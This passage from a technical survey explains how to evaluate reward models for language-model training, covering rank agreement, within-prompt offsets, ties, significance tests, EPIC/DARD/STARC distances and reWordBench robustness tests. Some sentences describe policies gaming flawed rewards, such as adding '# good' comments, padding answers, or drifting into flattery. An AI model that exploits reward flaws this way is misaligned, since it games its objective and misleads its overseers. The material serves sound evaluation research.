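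A more serious problem for screening is that xi can't detect a reversed sign. Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels (2023), in *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation*, prove that xi reaches its maximum whether the ranks run in ascending or descending order, so a candidate with its sign reversed in the code would get the best possible xi. That maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is only 0.5 for five outputs, so Dalitz and colleagues suggest dividing xi by it, which would turn 0.25 into 0.50. Xi also depends on which reward is used to sort the outputs, and sorting by the candidate instead changes the uncorrected value from 0.25 to 0.125. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found xi marginally better than the other measures at predicting the quality of trained policies, but anyone who uses it should also report tau to catch a reversed sign.

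None of these measures is very informative for a single prompt, because a random ranking of five outputs gets two or fewer pairs wrong about 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orders). Wen and colleagues, who also used five outputs per prompt, computed each measure within a prompt and then averaged over prompts.

### Why the comparison stays within a prompt

For a reward model trained on comparisons, it is a mistake to pool the scores for all prompts and compute a single correlation. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, raising both scores by the same amount leaves the predicted preference unchanged. A reward model could add 50 points to every poem and subtract 50 from every proof without changing its training loss. Comparisons within a prompt therefore can't establish whether a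 7 for a poem means the same as a 7 for a proof, but a pooled correlation treats the two as equal.

These offsets can create agreement or hide it. Here are two prompts with two outputs each:

| | Reference | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first output | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, second output | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, first output | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Prompt 2, second output | 3 | 2 | 9 |
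| Pooled Pearson's correlation | | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Inconsistency within prompts | | 100% | 0% |

Candidate 1 orders every pair of responses to the same prompt incorrectly, yet it correlates almost perfectly with the reference because both give higher scores to responses to prompt 1. Candidate 2 correlates poorly with the reference even though it orders every pair correctly.

Real scores show a milder version of this. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four responses to each from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after he subtracted each prompt's mean from its scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the pooled correlation mostly measured whether the two agreed on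 which prompts had good answers.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the offsets in reward models too. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same responses.

Translation research has a control for this problem. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a 2024 competition for translation metrics that included "sentinel" metrics, which use only part of the information. One uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and can't rank them. A developer comparing rewards could similarly include a scorer that uses only the prompt. Any apparent agreement between that scorer and the reference would come from pooling scores across prompts.

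The offsets result from how developers collect comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory also allows comparisons between outputs for different prompts, and argues that these can make labels more reliable because the outputs tend to differ more in quality. Training on ratings instead of comparisons also determines the offsets. For someone else's reward model, though, it is safer to assume that the offsets are arbitrary.

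### Agreement by chance

Staying within a prompt does not remove every source of empty agreement. In the greedy-against-sampled check, two rewards may agree simply because both usually score the greedy output higher. Suppose the reference prefers the greedy output in a share a of pairs and the candidate in a share b. If their preferences were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree whenever one picked the greedy output and the other the sampled one:

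expected inconsistency = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Cohen's kappa compares the observed inconsistency with this figure:

kappa = 1 − observed inconsistency / expected inconsistency

A kappa of 0 means that the rewards agree no more often than their general leanings would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. Take two candidates that both have an inconsistency of 40% with a reference that prefers the greedy output in 70% of pairs:

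| | Candidate with b = 0.7 | Candidate with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inconsistency | 42% | 50% |
| Observed inconsistency | 40% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reference prefers greedy, given that the candidate does | 71% | 80% |
| Reference prefers greedy, given that the candidate prefers sampled | 67% | 60% |

The two candidates have the same raw inconsistency, but the last two rows show why their kappas differ. Without looking at either candidate, we would estimate a 70% chance that the reference prefers the greedy output. Learning the first candidate's preference changes that estimate only slightly, to 71% or 67% depending on which output it prefers. Learning the second candidate's preference changes it to 80% or 60%.

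The candidate that always favours the greedy output gets a kappa of 0, even though its inconsistency against a reference with a = 0.8 is only 20%.

Kappa can be too strict, however. If the greedy output really is better in 70% of pairs, a candidate that usually prefers it is right to do so, but kappa counts only agreement beyond what this general preference would produce by chance. A developer who doesn't want to decide whether the preference should count can compare two random samples instead. With the order of the two samples randomised, each reward prefers the first one half the time, so expected inconsistency is 50% and kappa is 1 − 2d, the same as Kendall's tau.

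### Ties

Everything so far assumes that each reward gives different outputs different scores. This mostly holds for learned reward models, but rules and AI judges often produce ties. In data from a 2022 translation competition, Deutsch and colleagues found that the learned metric Metric-X gave tied scores to less than 1% of pairs, while a metric that prompted GPT-4 for a score tied 47% to 70%, depending on the languages. In Landesberg's experiment, the newer GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values and tied two-thirds of pairs.

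A pass/fail rule shows how much the treatment of ties matters. If the candidate in the first example instead gave P, Q, R and S one point and T zero, it would order four pairs correctly and tie on the other six.

| Treatment of pairs tied on the candidate | Inconsistency, original candidate | Inconsistency, pass/fail rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20% | 0% |
| Keep them in the total but never count them as disagreements | 20% | 0% |
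| Count each as half a disagreement | 20% | 30% |
| Count each as a full disagreement | 20% | 60% |

Under the first two treatments, a rule that can't distinguish four of the five outputs looks perfect. The rule also scores slightly higher on tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that most software uses when there are ties, at 0.63 against 0.60. Counting a tie as half a disagreement is usually fairest when the reference has a preference, because choosing at random between two tied outputs would pick the worse one half the time. In Landesberg's figures, the judge and the labels agreed on 67.6% of the pairs where neither tied, but counting the judge's ties as half right reduced this to 55.2%, not much better than chance.

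Ties on the reference are different, since they may mean that two outputs really are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, four of which human raters consider equally good. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the other two translations, so it gets one of 15 pairs wrong. Another gives the four tied translations different scores and gets six pairs wrong. Measures that drop pairs tied on the human score give the second metric 1.0 and the first only 0.78. Deutsch and colleagues instead count a pair as correct if the metric matches the human order or the human tie, which gives the first metric 0.93 and the second 0.60.

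That rule would unfairly penalize a learned reward that almost never gives exact ties. They therefore add a calibration step, which picks a threshold and treats smaller score differences as ties. Dropping pairs tied on the reference, as Lai and colleagues did, probably removes few pairs when the reference is a learned reward model, but could remove most of them when it is an AI judge.

Tau-b, Spearman's and Pearson's correlations are also undefined when a reward gives every output for a prompt the same score, and analysts usually leave such prompts out of the average. If the reward marks answers right or wrong and the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all five outputs get the same mark 59% of the time, so the average covers fewer than half of such prompts. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this makes the average easy to inflate. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide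 buckets, all the scores in the hardest groups tied, those groups dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a large margin. A report of any such average should state how many prompts it covers.

Sometimes it is better to avoid the ties. Landesberg showed GPT-5 pairs of responses, 7,000 in all, and asked which response in each pair was better, instead of scoring each response separately and comparing the scores. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement, counting ties as half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. He cautions that stricter tests with four responses did not always show such gains.

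### How many pairs are enough

An inconsistency d estimated from n independent pairs has a standard error of √(d(1 − d)/n). With d = 0.40 and 3,853 pairs, one for each training prompt in the question-answering task from *ALaRM*, the standard error is 0.79 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points. The interval grows to ±4.3 points with 500 pairs and ±9.6 with 100. Dropping ties also widens it, to ±2.8 points if 70% of the 3,853 pairs tie.

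Agreement between two rewards can be measured precisely and still be too weak to be useful. At 3,853 pairs, the kappa of 0.05 in the earlier example has an interval of about ±0.03, so the candidate's agreement with the reference is statistically distinguishable from chance but nearly worthless.

Comparing two candidates calls for a paired test, because both have scored the same outputs. Suppose one candidate disagrees with the reference on 1,541 of the 3,853 pairs (40%) and another on 1,464 (38%). The difference could be real even though their separate confidence intervals overlap. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one candidate disagrees with the reference. If the candidates were equally consistent with the reference, these pairs should split about evenly between them.

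| | Candidates err on mostly the same pairs | Candidates err on mostly different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first disagrees with the reference | 270 | 956 |
| Only the second disagrees with the reference | 193 | 879 |
| Test statistic, (difference)²/(sum) | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| p-value | 0.0003 | 0.07 |

The gap is 77 pairs in both columns. It is strong evidence of a difference when the candidates otherwise behave alike, and weak evidence when they differ on many other pairs. A developer who compares four candidates with each other runs six such tests and should require a p-value below about 0.008 in each, instead of 0.05.

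McNemar's test works for yes-or-no outcomes on independent pairs. With five outputs per prompt, the ten pairs share the same five scores, so treating them as independent would make the result look far too certain. The bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole prompts. It draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, recomputes both candidates' measures on that draw, and records the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Landesberg resamples prompts this way, as do Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. The method works for averages of tau, recovery or kappa.

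Dalitz and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the individual points that go into one xi, produces intervals that almost never contain the true value. Averaging one xi per prompt and resampling the prompts should avoid this problem, since it leaves each prompt's points intact.

Both tests also require that the candidates be evaluated on the same pairs. An analysis that drops each candidate's own ties compares the candidates on different data. Deutsch and colleagues found this problem in the 2022 competition, where the official correlations covered different groups of translations for different metrics, and comparing those correlations directly led to wrong conclusions.

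### Matching the measure to the use

If the developer will use the reward to pick one output from several, as in best-of-n, recovery is the most relevant measure and top-1 agreement is a useful supplement, because the order of the rejected outputs makes no difference. In Landesberg's main experiment, picking the response the judge scored highest out of four recovered only 21% of the possible gain, despite a respectable-looking pooled correlation of 0.47. The judge's top choice was the best response 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice.

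For training on relative scores within a group, as in GRPO, every output matters and so does the size of the gaps. Pearson's correlation rescales scores in the same way as GRPO, so within a prompt it equals the average product of the GRPO weights that the two rewards would assign:

| Output | Weight under the reference | Weight under the candidate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1.22 | +0.32 | 0.39 |
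| Q | +0.82 | +0.95 | 0.77 |
| R | 0 | +0.63 | 0 |
| S | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| T | −1.63 | −1.90 | 3.10 |

The products average 0.85. T accounts for almost three-quarters of their total, so the two rewards agree mainly on what to make less likely. Training on the candidate would reinforce R, which has an average score under the reference, about twice as strongly as P, the best output. So it makes sense to also report tau, and to recompute both measures without any broken outputs.

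Training on raw scores also depends on their scale, which neither rank measures nor Pearson's correlation can detect. With a drift penalty, doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. The slope from regressing the candidate's scores on the reference's, after subtracting each prompt's mean from both, shows the difference in scale. In the example, the slope is 33/30 = 1.1. Multiplying the candidate's scores by ten would raise it to 11 but leave the correlation at 0.85.

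Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither the ideal policy nor the GRPO weights, but it matters whenever code compares scores for different prompts. *ALaRM* makes such a comparison when it gives the aspect reward only to outputs whose holistic reward is above a threshold. If every answer to some question gets a high holistic reward, even poor answers can pass. Filtering a dataset by reward also compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of responses to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score. The subtraction didn't change the order of responses within any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, depending on the reward model. The average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

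So the prompt-level part of these scores contained useful information, at least on a dataset where human ratings also varied by prompt. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. Without it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts scored 0.12 points lower. A developer who uses a reward to select responses across prompts needs quality labels that are comparable across prompts, and should measure the average quality of what the reward selects. It is less clear whether better selection produces a better model, since a preliminary comparison found no difference between fine-tuning on data selected with the subtraction and without it.

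## Distances between reward functions that come with guarantees

A correlation or an inconsistency describes how two rewards score some outputs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the policy that training will produce. Researchers in robotics and control wanted such a guarantee because training a robot on a learned reward to test it can be slow and unsafe. They designed distances between reward functions, with theorems showing that if the distance is small enough, a policy trained on one reward loses little under the other. They call this loss regret. For a language model scored once per output, the distances reduce to a correlation within prompts, and the guarantees weaken quickly as training changes the policy.

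### Different numbers, same best policy

In the tasks these researchers study, an agent repeatedly takes an action and moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which policies are better. A reward and its opposite can also be arbitrarily close if all their values are tiny. Pearson's correlation solves both problems, but in multi-step tasks it is still affected by another harmless change.

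That change is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this never changes the best policy. Over a whole run the potentials cancel, except for the starting state's, which the agent can't influence. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task.

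Suppose an agent can be in one of two states, Left or Right, and can stay or switch at each step, with γ = 0.9. The original reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays in Right. The second reward adds potential-based shaping to the original, with a potential of 0 for Left and 10 for Right. The third reward instead adds a bonus of 3 for entering Right, with no penalty for leaving.

| | Original | Shaped | Entry bonus |
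|---|---|---|---|
| Left → Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left → Right | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Right → Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → Left | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Return from Left: enter Right and stay | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Return from Left: switch at every step | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Correlation with the original | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, but the entry bonus makes the agent shuttle back and forth forever, which earns nothing under the original reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition that shaping must not reward going round in a cycle, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known bugs in hand-made rewards to additions that break the potential rule. Correlation is about zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

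### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to separate them. It first rewrites each reward in a standard form that no longer depends on the shaping, a step known as canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

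The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. A high potential for s lowers the reward for every transition out of s, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels this effect. The term for s′ cancels the effect of the potential of s′, the state the agent enters, and the last term removes any constant.

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is −5 for leaving Right, 4.5 for leaving Left, and −0.25 overall. The canonical value of the move from Left to Right is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0.225. The original reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.25, which is also 0.225. The canonical values of the other three transitions match as well.

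EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards:

D = √((1 − correlation)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the original. The entry bonus has a canonical correlation of 0.34 with the original, so its distance is 0.57.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on simulated control tasks. In one, an agent accelerates along a line towards a target, and EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance of at most 0.001. Correlating the total return of whole episodes gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because shaping adds a constant that depends on where an episode starts, and the starts varied. Pooling scores across prompts causes the same problem.

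In another task, an agent steers around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by four methods, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and then trained policies on them. They measured the distances on two sets of transitions, one from a policy that acted at random and one from a mixture of that policy and an expert. Returns closer to zero are better. The last column is for a maze with the wall moved.

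| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, mixture | Return | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
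| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance coincided with a good policy, even in the changed maze. The adversarial methods also train a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze (−5.4 and −5.1). Only new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. So a reward may work for the policy trained alongside it and still produce a bad policy when a new one is trained on it.

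Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the check fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reached that spot and the expert almost never did, so on their transitions Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward. The mixture of the two policies revealed the difference because it got past the wall and then wandered to that spot more often.

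EPIC also has a regret bound. In a task with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal for the candidate loses at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for the true reward R. Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of R's values. K describes coverage: neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the sample used to compute D. If the sample omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K exists and the bound says nothing.

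Even with full coverage, the bound can be very loose. In the two-state example, K is 4 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the bound for the entry bonus is more than 180, although no policy's return can exceed 10. To bring the bound below 10, the distance would have to drop to about 0.03, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.998.

### DARD: keep to transitions that could happen

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it has to score transitions that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward wasn't trained on anything like that, so its score there is arbitrary, and such scores affect the distance. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment, which keeps the transitions it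 scores close to the reward's training data.

DARD and EPIC ranked two learned rewards differently in a simulated robot arm task. A policy trained on a reward fitted by regression had a return of 82.3, while one trained on a reward learned from preferences reached only 32.8. Measured on random actions, EPIC put the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the regression reward). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but this small gap didn't indicate how much worse the preference reward's policy would be. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward.

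Both points carry over to a reward that scores text token by token, where the state is the text so far. EPIC would have to score transitions such as one from half a poem to half a proof. DARD would avoid most such transitions, and the environment model it needs is already known because each action just appends a token. But two texts that differ by one token should often get almost the same score, and DARD probably handles that situation badly.

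Realistic transitions can still be missing from the sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe a grid of 100 cells with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both become less accurate when most of the transitions they average over are unsampled. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance with extra averaging terms to reduce this error and list screening rewards before training as one of its uses.

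### STARC: a distance that is small exactly when regret is small

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked what a distance must satisfy to be trustworthy in both directions. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under reward 1, and J₂(π) for its return under reward 2. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever reward 2 rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

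J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

The left side is the return lost under reward 1 when reward 2 is used to justify switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under reward 1, so a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to that gap. The same U must work for every pair of rewards. A distance is complete if some positive constant L gives a matching lower limit, so that a large distance always means some such switch would cause a large loss.

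EPIC is not sound, and a variant of the two-state example shows why. Two rewards now disagree about everything that can happen and agree about everything that can't:

| Event | Possible? | Pro-Right reward | Pro-Left reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in or switches to Right | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Agent stays in or switches to Left | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| Agent chooses "stay" but changes state | No | +100 | +100 |
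| Agent chooses "switch" but doesn't move | No | −100 | −100 |

Canonicalisation does not change these numbers, because the rewards for leaving each state already average zero. Over all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. Yet an agent trained on the pro-Left reward does as badly as possible under the pro-Right one. Replacing 100 with 1,000 shrinks the distance to 0.001, but the agent still does as badly as possible, so no constant U can work. EPIC's own bound still holds because it multiplies the distance by ‖R‖₂, which grows as fast as the distance shrinks. Skalse and colleagues argue that ‖R‖₂ is the wrong scale, because a developer cares about the loss relative to the returns that policies can achieve.

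Gleave and colleagues would let the user compute the correlation on realistic transitions only, which exposes the problem with this particular pair. Skalse and colleagues reply that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold when the two stages use different distributions.

A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance has three stages:

1. Canonicalise. This removes potential shaping and also any change that leaves the average reward of each action in each state the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 1 in both cases is equivalent to paying 0 and 2. Rewards for impossible events drop out entirely.
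2. Normalise, by dividing the result by its size, for example the square root of its summed squares.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

One way to canonicalise a reward is to fix any policy π, compute its expected future return V(s) from each state, and replace the reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that the action can lead to. For the two rewards in the table above, this removes the shared ±100 and leaves exact opposites, which are as far apart as two rewards can be.

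Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, and that DARD can do so in some environments.

In an experiment on random tasks with 32 states and 4 actions, covering 49,152 pairs of rewards, EPIC distances had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, DARD distances 0.782, and the comparable STARC distance 0.856. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The methods used to normalise rewards and measure the distance between them also matter a lot. When these were chosen badly, EPIC's canonicalisation gave a correlation of only 0.052.

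Larger tasks require estimating the distance from samples. In the robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its exact opposite. They attribute the inflation to noise that accumulates instead of cancelling, and note that the rewards were still ranked as expected. But the theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the distance, so it doesn't apply if a developer can trust only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues also say that STARC takes little computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues disagree, because estimating V in a large environment can take about as much computation as the training that the check was supposed to avoid.

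### One prompt, one output, one score

Most of this machinery disappears when a language model gets a single score for a complete output. The prompt is the only state in which the policy acts, the whole output is the action, and then the episode ends. V for a prompt is the average score of the policy's outputs to that prompt, and V after the end is zero. The canonical reward is therefore

r(x, y) − (average score of the outputs to prompt x)

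Canonicalising amounts to subtracting each prompt's mean score. Potential shaping becomes an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry formula also leaves undetermined. Skalse and colleagues describe an even simpler case, a single choice among options, where two scoring functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

What remains is the Pearson distance on the mean-subtracted scores:

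| Correlation after subtracting prompt means | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 |

Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.27 with the labels after he subtracted the prompt means, which corresponds to a distance of 0.60. A developer who has already computed the correlation learns nothing new about the candidate from the distance. The distance is useful because it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the candidate to the truth is at most the distance from the candidate to the reference plus the distance from the reference to the truth. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this to replace a true reward that is hard to obtain with an easier-to-obtain stand-in of known quality.

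If the candidate has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference, and the reference has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the two distances add up to 0.63, which guarantees only that the candidate's correlation with the true reward is at least 0.2.

### How far training can go before the guarantee runs out

In the one-step case we can derive a regret bound directly. Subtract the prompt means from both rewards and rescale each to a standard deviation of one over the initial policy's outputs. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between them is then 2D. Now suppose that training makes no output more than K times as likely as it was. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average difference between the rewards over the trained policy's outputs is at most 2D√(K − 1). This error can do damage twice, since the candidate may overrate the outputs it favours and underrate the ones the reference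 would have favoured. So

regret ≤ 4D√(K − 1)

in standard deviations of the reference, compared with the best policy that respects the same limit K.

Over the four ordinary answers, the length-bonus reward has a correlation of 0.993 with true quality, which gives a distance of 0.06. The padded 1,110-word answer is too rare under the initial policy to affect either number.

| How far the policy moves | K | Largest possible loss in quality |
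|---|---|---|
| It always writes answer A | 4 | 0.75 points |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.7 points |
| It writes three padded answers for every A | About 3 million | About 750 points |

Quality runs from 0 to 10, so the last guarantee rules nothing out, and in that case average quality falls from 5.5 to about 4.2. A low error on the initial policy's outputs limits regret only while training stays close to those outputs.

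*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the reward model is fitted to the outputs of a policy that then changes during training. Its proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run, giving more weight to existing examples that the current policy would be likely to generate.

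The bound is also useful only when the correlation is high. With the limit K, no policy can improve on the initial one by more than √(K − 1) standard deviations. The possible loss is smaller than that only if D is below 0.25, which requires a correlation above 0.875. A candidate with a correlation of 0.8 is therefore not guaranteed to improve the policy at all. It may still be a good candidate, because the bound assumes that every error falls where it does the most harm. In the maze experiment, distances predicted returns far better than the worst-case theorem guarantees.

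Low regret also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, predicts that optimising a slightly wrong reward may make the policy jump to a qualitatively different style. If the reference reward is 7.00 for a plain answer and 6.99 for a flattering one, an error of 0.02 in the candidate can reverse their order and switch every answer from plain to flattering. The regret under the reference reward is only 0.01, however much harm the flattery does.

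### Recent uses

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets that include ground-truth rewards. Robotics benchmarks often include them, and most of the recent uses found in a limited search come from robotics. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports EPIC distances for rewards that judge a robot's progress from video. On four simulated manipulation tasks, the new method's distances ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for the alternatives. This is a clear improvement, but even 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.56 with the true reward, and the worst alternative, at 0.71, was uncorrelated with it. On a furniture assembly task, the new method reached 0.07. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses lower EPIC distances as evidence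 that fine-tuning improved the rewards produced by vision-language models.

For language models, *Learning from Failures* (2025) compares recovered rewards with ground-truth scores using a measure it calls STARC, short for "Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation". Unlike the original STARC metrics, the paper's formula rescales and shifts the ground-truth scores to fit the candidate's as closely as possible, then averages the remaining squared errors. The result depends on the candidate's scale, so halving all of a candidate's scores cuts its error to a quarter. A candidate that gave every output the same score would get an error of zero, the best possible value. The formula also fits one shift for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt, so harmless offsets between prompts count as errors. None of the theorems about STARC apply to this measure, so readers need to know which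 formula produced a "STARC distance" for a language-model reward before relying on those guarantees.

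## Testing whether a reward agrees with itself

Every comparison so far has needed a second reward, which may share the candidate's flaws. A developer can instead change the text that the candidate scores and check whether the scores change as they should. Suppose the question is "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?", and the policy answers "7" in one output and "8" in another.

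| Change | Output that should score higher |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Reword the question | 7 |
| Put both answers in bold | 7 |
| Score both outputs again | 7 |
| Change 12 apples to 13 | 8 |
| Remove the question | Neither |

The second, third and fourth rows test whether irrelevant factors affect the reward, and the last two test whether relevant ones do. A reward needs both kinds of test, since one that always scored "7" higher, whatever the question, would pass the first four rows.

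### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 supposedly harmless changes to RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse output. Some changes add meaningless text around the prompt and outputs. Others imitate noise in real inputs, such as typos or a paraphrase written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024, seven that score one output at a time and three that choose between two. These are the results for one of the ten, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2:

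| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and outputs | 91% | 92% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Mathematics: exchange the two answer formats | 95% | 73% |
| Code: "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Code: "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse | 93% | 22% |

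The mathematics result comes from a quirk of RewardBench, where correct solutions always put the final answer in a LaTeX box and wrong ones always put it under an "Answer" heading. The model had partly been using the box to identify correct solutions. InternLM2-20B-Reward didn't have this problem and scored 94% before the exchange and 95% after. The code comments are a more artificial test, but a policy trained on a reward with this weakness could raise its score by writing "# good" after every line.

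The fall in accuracy understates how often rankings changed, because a change can also turn a wrong ranking into a right one. Paraphrasing lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75%, so it reversed at least 16% of the rankings, and 34% if it also corrected every earlier mistake. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 70% to 91%. This is also a failure, because a meaningless comment reversed at least a fifth of the rankings. Counting reversals directly avoids this problem and needs no labels.

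The most accurate of the seven scoring models also lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues found that even when rankings stayed the same, the scores often shifted a lot. GRPO compares outputs that all differ in wording, so these shifts directly affect its weights.

### Training a reward to ignore wording

The remedy that Wu and colleagues tried was to penalise the reward model in training for scoring an output and its paraphrase differently. For each output y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, the training loss is

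(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

They set α to 10 and compared the resulting reward model with one trained on the first term alone. Accuracy on the changed text is averaged over all the changes that apply.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
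| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
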